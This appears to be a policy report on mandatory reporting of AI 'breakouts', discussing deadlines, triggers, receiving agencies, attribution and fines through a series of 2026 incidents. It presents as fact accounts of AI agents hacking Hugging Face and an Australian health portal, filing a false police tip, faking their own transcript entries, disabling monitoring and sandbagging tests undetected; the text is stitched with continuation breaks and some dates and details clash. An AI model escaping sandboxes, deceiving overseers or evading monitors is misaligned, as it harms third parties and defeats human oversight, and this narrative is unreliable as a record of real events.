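The US test is classified, which makes it harder to train for, but a secret threshold is a poor basis for a legal duty because developers cannot tell when they have crossed it. Under the June order, the director of the NSA helps to set the standard and also decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement for lacking outside validation and recommends that independent research centres with government contracts check the assessments. A law could also require every large developer to submit its models, so that developers would not have to guess whether a model qualified.

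A reporting rule would still need to specify when to repeat the test. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, wrote that the voluntary framework applies only to models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities" and not to minor new versions, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). That avoids needless work, but Mythos Preview went from 3 successes in 10 to 6 in 10 without a new version number. A rule could require a new test after a set amount of further training.

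The model may also distort the result by deliberately underperforming. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this in tests without its monitors detecting it. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so the finding does not show that Astra hides its abilities on its own. Still, because a model could underperform undetected, a low score is weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger.

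Mandatory tests would also create more opportunities for breakouts. The UK institute disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its routine hacking tests. It has since changed its security arrangements. A law that required more tests would also need to require secure places to run them.

### A first success

A law could instead require a report the first time a model completes a defined task. The date of that first completion would serve much like the date of an incident. For Mythos Preview, it would have been the day the model first completed "The Last Ones".

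A developer could delay that date by making fewer attempts. The table gives the chance that a capable model fails every time, assuming the attempts are independent.

| Model's true success rate | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 per cent | 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 30 per cent | 70% | 34% | 3% |
| 60 per cent | 40% | 6% | 0.01% |

A model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time is unlikely to go undetected in a test of ten attempts, but one that succeeds 10 per cent of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing all ten. A 10 per cent success rate might be enough for an attacker, since a program can easily try again. The law would therefore need to set a minimum number of attempts as well as a token budget.

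The first success also loses its value as a warning once many models can do the same. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" soon after Mythos Preview did, and an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, had already got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, according to the AI Security Institute. An agency would therefore have to replace the task regularly.

A test on real software would stay useful for longer. A law could require a report when a model first finds a zero-day in a widely used, well-protected program and turns it into a working exploit without human help. A model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about, and the task should get harder as makers fix their programs. Astra did this in OpenAI's tests. The result would still depend partly on chance, because some programs may contain an easy flaw and others may not. The rule would work best as a backstop, requiring a report even if the developer had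 not yet decided that its own threshold had been met.

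## When the deadline starts and how long it runs

Three periods separate a breakout from a report to the government. Detection time lasts until the developer learns of the breakout. Decision time lasts until the developer works out whether it has to report the breakout. The legal window is the time the law then allows for filing. A deadline can make a company decide and file faster, but it does little to speed up detection.

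The Philadelphia police heard about Claude's false tip after 81 days, and detecting it took 72 of those days. Even a law requiring a report within 24 hours of discovery would not have produced one until day 73.

### Deadlines applied to two cases

OpenAI's intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal had a longer decision time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the portal on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion internally by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of past runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September.

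According to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave a slightly different date for the access, 18 July, but the released documents are better evidence. The total delay is 83 days if both dates are in Australian time. The figure of 84 days, which TechRadar also gives, probably counts from the American date of the access to the Australian date of the email.

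The exact day OpenAI noticed the access is not public, but it was no later than 12 August. OpenAI therefore took at most 54 days to detect the access, and then at least 29 days to send its email. The table assumes that the law covers both events, and counts each deadline from 28 September for the false tip and from 12 August for the portal.

| Deadline after discovery | False tip: report due | Compared with 7 October | Medicare: report due | Compared with 10 September |
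| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 hours | 29 September (day 73) | 8 days earlier | 13 August (day 55) | 28 days earlier |
| 72 hours | 1 October (day 75) | 6 days earlier | 15 August (day 57) | 26 days earlier |
| Seven days | 5 October (day 79) | 2 days earlier | 19 August (day 61) | 22 days earlier |
| 15 days | 13 October (day 87) | 6 days later | 27 August (day 69) | 14 days earlier |

A 15-day rule would have let Anthropic wait longer than it did. In the Medicare case, any of the four deadlines would have helped, and having a deadline matters much more than whether it is 24 hours or seven days.

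Those weeks mattered because the portal had a flaw that let an outsider run instructions on its server without a password. Services Australia took the portal offline five days after OpenAI's email. At that pace, a report on 13 August would have led the agency to take it offline by 18 August, and nobody else could have used the flaw in the following four weeks.

Filing on time would not have guaranteed a quick response. OpenAI's email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard of the incident only after nine days.

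### What starts the clock

A law could start the deadline when the breakout happens. This is the only starting point that directly pushes companies to detect breakouts quickly, since a company with poor monitoring would miss its deadlines. But under a 24-hour rule, Anthropic would have broken the law on 19 July without knowing that Claude had written to the police. By the time it found the tip, reporting it would have meant admitting to being ten weeks late. A company that expected this might prefer not to search its old transcripts.

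Starting the deadline at discovery avoids punishing a company for what it did not know, but it also rewards ignorance. The law has to define whose knowledge counts. At OpenAI, an internal team saw the message board in May, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it in July. If the deadline starts only when senior managers know, a company gets more time when its staff are slow to pass on bad news. If it starts when any engineer knows, the company has a reason to train its staff to pass on warnings, though it may also report many false alarms.

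Under CIRCIA and the FRONTIER Act, the reporting period starts when the company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. This gives staff time to tell a break-in from a faulty alert. A court can ask what a sensible company would have concluded from the same facts, so deliberately ignoring the evidence is a weak defence. But a company can try to delay the start of the period by prolonging its investigation and not putting a conclusion in writing.

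The SEC's four-business-day deadline starts only when a listed company determines that an incident is material to investors. The company therefore largely controls when the period starts, and it may decide that the incident is not material. A company could easily have judged the Medicare intrusion immaterial. Services Australia first rated the impact as "low", and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive".

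OpenAI's own disclosure policy raises a similar problem, because it puts no firm limit on the total delay if OpenAI decides when an incident is ready to disclose. A ministerial staff member quoted by Information Age understood that OpenAI would publish incidents that were "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Those periods would have ended on 20 and 28 August if counted from 12 August.

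Reasonable belief is probably the best of these starting points, provided the law also limits the time for investigation. The reporting period could start when the company reasonably believes that a breakout has occurred, or 72 hours after the first credible alert if that comes sooner. A company with an unresolved alert would then have to report briefly that it still does not know what happened.

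A clear trigger would also save time. In September, OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had "a clear standard" for reporting misaligned behaviour in training and testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*. Without one, staff have to debate whether to report each new kind of event, so even a well-meaning company may take weeks.

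### China's deadlines of one to four hours

China has much shorter deadlines for cyber incidents. They took effect on 1 November 2025 and run from when a network operator becomes aware of an incident. China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, an English translation of the official text, gives the limits:

- one hour if the incident affects critical information infrastructure
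- two hours if the operator belongs to a central government body
- four hours for other operators.

The rules also give the authority that receives a report about critical infrastructure half an hour to pass the most serious cases to national agencies. This limit does not apply to the company.

Operators can meet such deadlines partly because the rules exclude small incidents. One threshold is disruption to water, electricity or other daily services for more than 100,000 people (Morgan Lewis, *China issues new cybersecurity incident reporting framework*, 2025). The first report can also be brief. If an operator cannot yet assess the cause or likely consequences, it reports what it knows about the affected systems, the event and its response so far, and has 24 hours to supply the rest. A full analysis is due within 30 days after the incident ends.

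Even a four-hour rule would have done little to shorten the longest delays of 2026. The police would have heard about the false tip on day 72 instead of day 81, and Services Australia would have heard about the portal by 12 August or early the next day. Both reports would have come at most 20 hours sooner than under a 24-hour rule, and neither event would likely have reached China's thresholds anyway.

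A more useful rule for detection requires operators to have contracts that oblige their outside security and maintenance firms to tell them about incidents. A similar rule for AI developers would cover firms such as Irregular, which ran the test environment in Anthropic's first three incidents. A developer would then learn of a breakout even if only its contractor had seen the evidence.

The Chinese regulator argues in Huanqiu's *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* that prompt reporting helps the authorities deal with an incident and stop the harm from spreading. This is a good reason to demand a fast warning, but the authorities can begin containing an attack without a full explanation.

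### A warning, then facts, then causes

A 72-hour deadline can come too late to warn victims of a fast-moving AI agent, and it can also leave too little time to find the cause. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may develop faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk. OpenAI's agents first entered Hugging Face on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. Even if OpenAI had noticed the first entry immediately, a warning sent at the end of a 72-hour period would have arrived on 14 July, after the attack was over. The malicious package that Claude published was online for about an hour.

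A developer should warn a victim as soon as it can identify the affected system, without waiting to finish a report for the government. In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must "immediately disclose" incidents, according to Hoefer. That may be the right standard for a warning, but a regulator would find it hard to prove that a company had broken it. A maximum number of hours would be easier to enforce.

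The causes of an incident take much longer to establish. In July Anthropic described its first three incidents as an "operational failure" because the tests had been connected to the internet by mistake. On 9 September, 47 days after identifying the incidents, it added two problems with the model to its explanation, according to The Standard's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI model hacking incident during testing*. Claude had discounted or misread evidence that it was on the real internet and had been willing to take harmful actions to complete its task. A final report after 72 hours would probably have mentioned only the faulty connection, and a regulator might have accepted a corrected network setting as the whole remedy.

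Staged reporting sets a separate deadline for each kind of information. The developer first sends a short warning covering what the agent did, which systems it reached, whether it is still active and whom to call. A second report adds a timeline, technical traces and the safeguards in use. The last covers the causes and what the developer has changed. NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act already follow this pattern. According to the Future of Life Institute, the EU's AI code of practice requires updates every four weeks after the first report and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. Those later stages would suit a breakout well, but even the code's shortest deadline for a first report, two days, is slow for a warning.

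The Medicare case shows why the second report matters. OpenAI's email described the flaw and listed the agent's actions, but KBIA reports that the government was not confident it understood those actions until a technical briefing on 22 September, 12 days after the email. By then, OpenAI had known about the intrusion for at least 41 days. It held the agent's records, so it could probably have supplied a timeline within 72 hours of discovery.

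Staged reports take up staff time when the staff are busiest, and early information is often wrong. The first form should therefore be short enough to complete in minutes, and the developer should be free to correct it. An agency would also have to treat first reports as provisional, or companies would wait to report until they were certain.

### Monitoring and log review

A law could shorten detection time directly by requiring developers to look for breakouts. NIST, NSA and CISA already advise them to define each agent's limits and plant canaries, according to The Vanguard USA. A canary is a decoy, such as a false password, that no agent has a legitimate reason to use, so using it sets off an alarm. The agencies also recommend that people and AI systems try to defeat the monitors before a real agent does.

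In Anthropic's first three incidents, a simpler check might have been enough. The tests were meant to have no internet connection, so any outbound traffic was a sign of trouble. Rep. Casar's office asked Anthropic whether anyone had noticed such traffic before 23 July, whether network logs existed and who was responsible for reviewing them. A law could require a log of outside connections, an alert when a supposedly closed test makes one, and a named person who has to respond.

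This check would not have caught the false tip, because Anthropic had deliberately given that agent internet access. To catch it, a monitor would have had to read the form and recognise that its contents were invented. Alerts also don't help if staff let the test continue, as they did at OpenAI in June.

Periodic reviews can catch what live monitoring misses. If Anthropic had been required to review every transcript within 30 days, and the reviewers had recognised the false tip, it would have discovered the tip by 17 August. A 24-hour rule would then have produced a report by 18 August, 50 days before the police heard. The 24-hour rule alone would have produced a report eight days earlier than the police heard. In the Medicare case, the two rules together would have produced a report by 20 July, which is 52 days early, compared with 28 days under the 24-hour rule alone.

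No team of people could read every transcript at this scale, and the AI tools that help with the reading make mistakes. Checking a random sample takes less work. A developer that checks one run in every hundred has a 99 per cent chance of missing a single bad run, but if 700 agents join an attack, as at Hugging Face, the chance of missing all of them is under 0.1 per cent. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to catch swarms, but developers would need to review all of the riskiest work, such as hacking tests and runs with weakened safeguards.

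How long developers keep records also matters. Under the US federal baseline, agencies keep their own computer logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* (2026). Under that rule, Anthropic could still in August have retrieved the records of its January incident. The records of the 19 visa applications could have been deleted by late September 2026, if Claude submitted the applications in August 2025, as a State Department official said.

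A requirement to keep all logs would be hard to justify. An earlier federal rule demanded vast quantities of logs, and the White House budget office later found this "neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies", according to Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026). AI developers could be required to keep logs only from riskier runs, but for longer than a year. They should store the logs where agents cannot alter them, since OpenAI's agents faked entries in some of their own transcripts.

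When detection is slow, the victim can also lose evidence because its logs expire. TechRadar gives 90 days as a typical period for keeping logs. If Services Australia had followed that practice, its records of 19 June would have expired on 17 September, and its staff were still checking logs against OpenAI's account on 18 September.

### Searching past runs after a first incident

Anthropic and OpenAI found many of the known cases by reviewing old transcripts, so a law could require such a search after any serious breakout. The developer would look for other runs with the same model, contractor, network setting or type of behaviour. The duty could also extend to other companies, because Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's announcement. An agency that learned of a new escape route could order every frontier developer to check for it.

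Speed and completeness conflict here too. Anthropic's quick search in July missed the January incident. The company chose that method partly to disclose incidents quickly, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident Months After It Happened*. A law could accept a quick search first and require a fuller one within, say, 60 days.

The result of a search also depends on what the developer looks for. Anthropic did not find the false police tip or the visa forms when it searched for further break-ins, so an order to search would have to specify the behaviour to look for as well as the period to cover.

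Developers should also have to list the runs they searched and those they left out. An agency could then compare the list with the developer's record of all tests and ask about any gap.

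## Who reports, who receives the report and what follows

In most of the breakouts of 2026, the developer had the best evidence but not all of it. Outside firms ran some of the tests, and the victims had their own logs. A reporting law has to specify which of these organisations must report and name an agency that can act on the reports.

### Developers, testers, hosts and users

A developer testing its own model should have to report a breakout, because it has the agents' transcripts and can stop the test. The duty should also apply when the developer hires someone else to run the test, because developers could otherwise avoid it by using contractors. Irregular provided the test environment for Anthropic's first three incidents, and Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, according to Fischer and Presta.

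The testing firm should have to tell the developer immediately, and tell the government if the developer has not reported the incident itself within, say, a day. Developers are the firm's customers, so it may hesitate to report them unless the law requires it to. Public bodies that test models need the same rule, since agents also acted against real people and organisations during a test at the UK's AI Security Institute.

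A cloud company usually cannot see what a customer's agent is doing, and most customers would object if it could. But it knows who rented which machine and when. The law should require it to keep those records and answer investigators quickly, which is more realistic than expecting it to recognise a breakout.

According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's May workshop noted that cloud providers, resellers and other suppliers may control the technical records and the means of fixing a fault. They wanted contracts to include audit rights and duties to notify and to preserve evidence. Such clauses would help companies warn one another but would not by themselves get a report to the government.

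A business that uses somebody else's model may need to report incidents itself. Suppose a hotel chain connects an agent running on a model from Larch, the hypothetical developer, to its booking system, and the agent gets into a travel agency's database. The hotel chain chose the agent's permissions and is likely to learn of the problem first, so it should report the intrusion and tell Larch. Larch can then check whether the same thing has happened to other customers.

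A reporting duty on businesses that use AI agents could cover a vast number of them. Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026. They argue that laws based on the computing power used in training cannot account for agents, and that autonomy, tool use and the setting in which an agent works are better measures of risk. They are probably right about the risk, but a rule based on those measures would be harder to apply than a numerical threshold. A law could limit the burden by requiring reports from ordinary businesses only when their agent enters another organisation's system without permission.

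Victims should keep their existing duties under cyber law, but a breakout law can't rely on victims to report, because some never notice the intrusion. Other people sometimes do, such as the independent researchers who found the agents on DseWiki and had no duty to tell anyone. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones and a channel the public can easily use. The agency would have to check tips from the public carefully, but it could ask the developer about a credible one.

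### Finding out whose agent it was

Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had attacked it, but not whose agent it was. A victim's logs typically show the network addresses the traffic came from, the accounts the intruder used and the commands it ran. An address points to a computer, whose owner may be another victim. OpenAI's agents had used other companies' systems to reach Hugging Face, so anyone tracing the traffic could have first identified a company that had done nothing wrong.

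Both companies' records held clues that pointed to OpenAI, and a government agency could have combined them much sooner. There are few frontier developers, so the agency could send the victim's technical evidence to all of them and require each to search its logs within 24 hours. If an agency had sent a request on 16 July, when Hugging Face published its notice, OpenAI's answer would have been due on 17 July, two days before its own alarm went off. The attack on Hugging Face was over by then, but OpenAI might have stopped the tests before the agents broke into its own infrastructure on 19 July.

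A request like this works only if developers keep their logs and search them honestly. It would not help much if the attacker were a criminal using a stolen model or a developer in a country that ignored the request.

Zaheed Kara's September 2026 brief for GovAI recommends requiring more reliable ways to trace agents to their source. One possibility is for agents to present a digitally signed label naming their developer whenever they contact a website. With such a label, the Philadelphia police could have seen where the false tip came from as soon as they looked at it. But an agent that breaks out through another company's computer could operate without the label, so labels would work best for milder cases, and the agency would still need to be able to question developers.

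### Models that anyone can download

Attribution is even harder with open-weight models, because the developer receives no transcripts from copies that other people run and cannot switch those copies off. Matias and Zhang therefore argue that every company in the chain that supplies and deploys a model should report.

In a June 2026 experiment, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to the next, that changed its strategy as it spread. If a criminal released such a worm, there might be no operator willing or able to report it. The criminal would stay silent, and because the models ran on local machines, their developer would not know about the attack and no AI company's servers would hold a record of it.

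The victims, security firms and cloud hosts that saw the worm would have to report it. Identifying the model would matter less than in the Hugging Face case, because its developer could not stop the copies. Knowing which model it was could still help defenders understand how it tends to behave.

None of this justifies exempting open-weight developers. Before they publish the weights, they can observe a breakout in their own tests as well as any other developer can. A report on the model's exploit capability is also most useful before publication, because nobody can recall the weights afterward.

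### The White House Super Intelligence Force

The United States has not yet settled who would receive these reports. On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) lists the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, head of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Defense Department.

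Anthropic disclosed the visa forms and the false police tip a few days later. The Force responded that notifying the government and repairing the harm was a national security duty and "not optional". It warned that it would not tolerate late notice, according to the Polish news report *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* from RMF24.

The Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so its statement could not create a duty that a court would enforce. Some news outlets treated the statement as a new legal requirement, but even UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* describes no sanctions and no way of checking that companies comply. RMF24 found no penalties in the statement either.

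*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period for its work. Counted from that day, the period ends on 12 February 2027. Michael was assigned to design the reporting process. In an account quoted in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the White House promises "early warnings and systemized notifications" of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safeguards) and other problems. The members did not discuss any new laws or rules.

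MeriTalk reports that Clayton cited the visa forms two days later as an example of why the Force was considering mandatory reporting. The earlier statement had presumably not made reporting mandatory, since the Force was still considering it.

Progress since then has been slow. On 12 November, Michael told the Force about progress on national standards for developers' incident reports, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. In early December, administration officials met the companies that had signed the voluntary White House accord. The companies agreed that by 31 December they would hire outside auditors and announce how they would stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways. The White House summary in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* does not mention a duty to report when those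 controls fail.

Officials do have some leverage. Michael has threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls*. That threat would worry any developer with foreign customers, but it is poorly suited to dealing with a report that arrives three days late. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor has pointed to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility. Those laws may make a developer pay for harm, but they don't specify whom it must notify or by when.

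### Which agency should receive reports

Michael could send the reports to several existing agencies. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, distinguishes recipients that regulate the companies concerned from those that do not. A regulator can demand missing information, but companies may speak more freely to an agency that cannot punish them.

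CISA is in the best position to act on an urgent warning. It will receive victims' reports once CIRCIA's rule takes effect, and if developers also reported to it, it could match their reports with the victims'. Under that arrangement, CISA would have had evidence from both Hugging Face and OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. Its main weaknesses are that it has little authority over AI developers and that the CIRCIA rule is late. The White House also left it out of the Force. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that without CISA the Force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators.

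NIST has more of the expertise needed to judge how a model behaved. Its AI centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST writes standards and doesn't regulate AI developers, so engineers might be more candid with it. But because it mostly writes guidance, it would need new staff and procedures before it could handle a break-in outside office hours.

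The NSA can protect secret material and already helps run the government's classified tests of hacking ability. A Senate bill by Mark Warner would replace voluntary access to models with a mandatory NSA review, backed by penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The NSA is well suited to assessing exploit capabilities but less so to receiving breakout reports, because victims abroad may not want an American intelligence agency to hold details of their weaknesses.

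The FRONTIER Act and Representative Moran's bill would both send reports to the Commerce Department, which includes NIST. According to PolicyRisk, Moran's bill would let Commerce issue subpoenas and share reports with other agencies to stop threats, and would give it 180 days to set procedures for protecting what it shared. But Commerce also promotes American business, which gives it a reason to keep an embarrassing incident quiet.

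CISA would be the better recipient for breakout reports, because a warning becomes less useful with each hour of delay. Capability reports need expert review more than speed, so NIST's centre would be better for those. Developers would not have to file twice if one online form sent each report to the right agency and copied the other. Commerce could still enforce the duty to report.

State agencies complicate this. New York's law established an office called DIGIT to monitor incidents, according to Matias and Zhang, and California's reports go to its emergency services office. The same form could also go to those offices if federal law left the states' requirements in place.

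### When the victim is in another country

OpenAI notified Australia about the Medicare portal late, and it sent the notice to the wrong place, a public inbox. Fischer and Presta report that the company later admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. But an earlier email to the same inbox might also have gone unread for a day and a half.

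Governments could publish a single contact for AI incidents and have someone monitor it at all hours. Developers would then have no excuse for reporting an incident to a tip-off address, and whoever received the report would know which ministers and technical staff to call. In many countries, the national cyber response team could do this job.

A developer should notify a foreign victim directly as well as through its own government. Suppose the law gives Larch 24 hours to report a breakout to an American agency, and gives the agency another 24 hours to tell its Australian counterpart. The Australian government might then hear two days after Larch discovered the breakout, and the victim later still. Larch can avoid these delays by contacting the victim and both governments at the same time. The American agency should still contact its counterpart, because a small foreign organisation may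 not believe an email from an unfamiliar company saying that an AI has broken into its systems.

Notifying other governments also matters when governments distrust each other. If an agent from an American test broke into a Chinese power company, the Chinese government could easily mistake it for an attack by the American government. On 25 September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. American officials could use such a channel to tell China early that the intrusion was an accident, though the Chinese government might doubt them without technical evidence. They could do this only if the developer had told them about the intrusion, so the channel cannot replace a duty on developers to report to their own government.

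### What a report should contain

The first report should contain only what the developer can find out quickly. The final report should include enough detail for someone outside the company to check the explanation.

| Subject | First report | Final report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The event | What the agent did, when, and whether it is still active | A full timeline, including missed warnings |
| The victims | Systems and accounts known to be affected, and whether their owners know | Every organisation affected, including those the agent used on the way, and when each heard |
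| The model | Its name and version, and whether it is on the market | The exact saved version, its instructions, tools and permissions |
| Safeguards | Which ones were switched off or failed | Why they failed, and which attempts they blocked |
| Evidence | Confirmation that deletion of logs has stopped | A list of preserved records, with any gaps or signs of tampering |
| Next steps | What the developer has shut down, and a contact | The causes, the repairs and the results of a search for similar runs |

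The model's version matters because two versions with the same name can behave differently. One saved version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often as another on a simulated attack. The developer should keep the exact version involved and allow investigators to run it under supervision. Investigators may still have to repeat the test many times before they see the behaviour again.

According to Hoefer, the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA calls for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did and a root-cause analysis. Records of the surrounding computers, accounts and suppliers also matter, because a transcript may not show how an outside firm configured the network.

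Preserving all records creates a privacy problem. Participants in the NIST workshop pointed out that prompts, outputs and records of tool use can contain sensitive information, according to MeriTalk. After a breakout, the developer's logs may also contain data that the agent took from the victim. The victim will probably want the developer to delete that data, but investigators may need it to establish what the agent saw. A reasonable compromise would be to seal a copy, record everyone who opens it and delete it when the investigation ends.

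### What GovAI recommends

Kara argues that existing rules do not reliably ensure that anyone reports a serious incident, investigates it independently or uses the findings to improve safety across the industry. He notes that voluntary investigations found concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

His seven recommendations respond to those gaps. The table sets each one beside a fact from 2026 that supports it.

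| Recommendation | Supporting fact |
| --- | --- |
| Require reports of near misses | The takeover of OpenAI's package server harmed no outsider, but it came six days before agents entered Hugging Face |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased model |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious cases | OpenAI had to agree to the questions its outside investigators examined |
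| Require more reliable agent attribution | Hugging Face could not identify the developer |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | Anthropic found its January break-in in August, in old transcripts |
| Pilot safe harbours, which limit how the government can use a report against the company that files it | A developer that reports a break-in may be giving evidence against itself |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | OpenAI restarted its tests two days after finding the takeover, and agents reached the internet the next day |

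The recommendations depend on one another. An independent investigator can do little if the developer has deleted the logs, and a wider duty to report near misses will mostly just add records to a database unless somebody follows up on the reports.

### Investigations, warnings and repairs

In September, Senator Edward Markey introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act, which would create an independent five-member federal body to examine major cyber incidents and emerging risks from AI, ExecutiveGov reports. The board would have no regulatory role. That could make engineers more willing to talk to it, but another agency would have to issue any orders based on its findings.

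To improve on the METR investigation, a board would need powers that Wijk and colleagues did not have. It should be able to search the developer's records itself, question staff and run the model involved. It should also have its own computing budget so that it does not rely on free use of the developer's models. Matias and Zhang call for strong standards on conflicts of interest in incident reporting, and these should also cover the investigators.

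They also warn that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise the problem. Investigators should therefore check a model's account of its own behaviour against network logs and other records. This would take a lot of time, so the board could investigate only a few cases a year. The agency that receives the reports should help choose the cases, since a developer has an interest in calling its own incident minor.

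Other developers can't wait months for the board's conclusions. Once a first report describes a new way out of a sandbox, the agency should quickly send them a technical warning. The warning can leave out the company's name and, if the flaw has no fix yet, describe only a temporary defence. If OpenAI had reported the takeover of its package server on 5 July, other developers could have checked their own that week.

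Voluntary routes for such warnings already exist. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the companies that have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. But the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of how they use the agreement unclear. In July 2026, the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). An agency could use both routes, but it should also record who received each warning and what they did about it.

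The last task is to check the repair. Hoefer notes that the October guidance tells developers to strengthen their controls before they restart a system. After a serious breakout, a law could also require the developer to show that the repair works, for instance by running the same model in the repaired sandbox with only decoy systems within reach. OpenAI's agents got out so soon after the July restart that even a short trial might have exposed the weakness.

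Someone outside the project should run that trial. The auditors that companies promised to hire under the White House accord could do it, but each would be checking the company that pays it. Kupor has suggested that auditors report to company boards while officials remain able to verify compliance. After a breakout, that would work only if the agency got the auditor's results as soon as the board did and had the power to repeat the trial.

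## Whether companies would report: penalties, protections and evidence

OpenAI published a long technical report on the Hugging Face attack in August. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the attack, and his complaint uses some of OpenAI's disclosures against it. One is an October report that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

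Bonta also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the company told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the suit unfairly singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has found.

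### Reasons to stay silent

A useful report explains which safeguard failed, when staff noticed and what they already knew. Other developers need those facts to avoid the same failure. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor could use the same facts to establish what the company knew and when. Rivals could also learn about an unreleased model from the report, and customers might leave.

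A company can avoid much of this by reviewing fewer transcripts, without hiding anything it knows. Suppose Larch, the hypothetical developer, and a competitor each have 20 breakouts in a year. Larch reviews every transcript and finds all 20. The competitor reviews one in 20 and finds, on average, one. If both report what they find, Larch looks 20 times more dangerous because it reviewed more transcripts.

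*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites research suggesting that firms may deliberately keep fewer records if they fear that incident reports will end up in court. A reporting duty could then leave investigators with less evidence, even if they receive more reports.

### Fines and the chance of discovery

A fine has to make silence more expensive than reporting. Suppose reporting a break-in would cost Larch $5 million in lawsuits and lost business. If Larch stays silent, it pays nothing unless somebody finds out, in which case it pays the same $5 million plus a fine.

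The table shows the fine at which staying silent and reporting cost a company the same on average. If reporting costs L and the chance of discovery is p, that fine is L(1 − p)/p. The last column assumes that legal protection for a timely report halves the cost of reporting to $2.5 million.

| Chance of discovery | Fine needed without protection | Fine needed with protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 per cent | $45 million | $20 million |
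| 20 per cent | $20 million | $7.5 million |
| 50 per cent | $5 million | None |
| 80 per cent | $1.25 million | None |

The example uses invented figures and leaves out a real company's concern for its reputation and the extra damage from a cover-up. On these figures, California's maximum fine of $1 million for a missed report would be enough to deter a company from staying silent only if the chance of discovery were at least 83 per cent. The real chance may be much lower, since neither of the hacked companies that Anthropic reached in July had noticed the intrusion. CIRCIA sets no fine for a missed report. The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover is a stronger deterrent for a large company because it grows with the company's sales.

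Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation under California's unfair competition law. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be only $200,000, though a court might count violations differently. He also wants OpenAI to repay losses, give up profits and change its practices, which could matter far more than the penalties.

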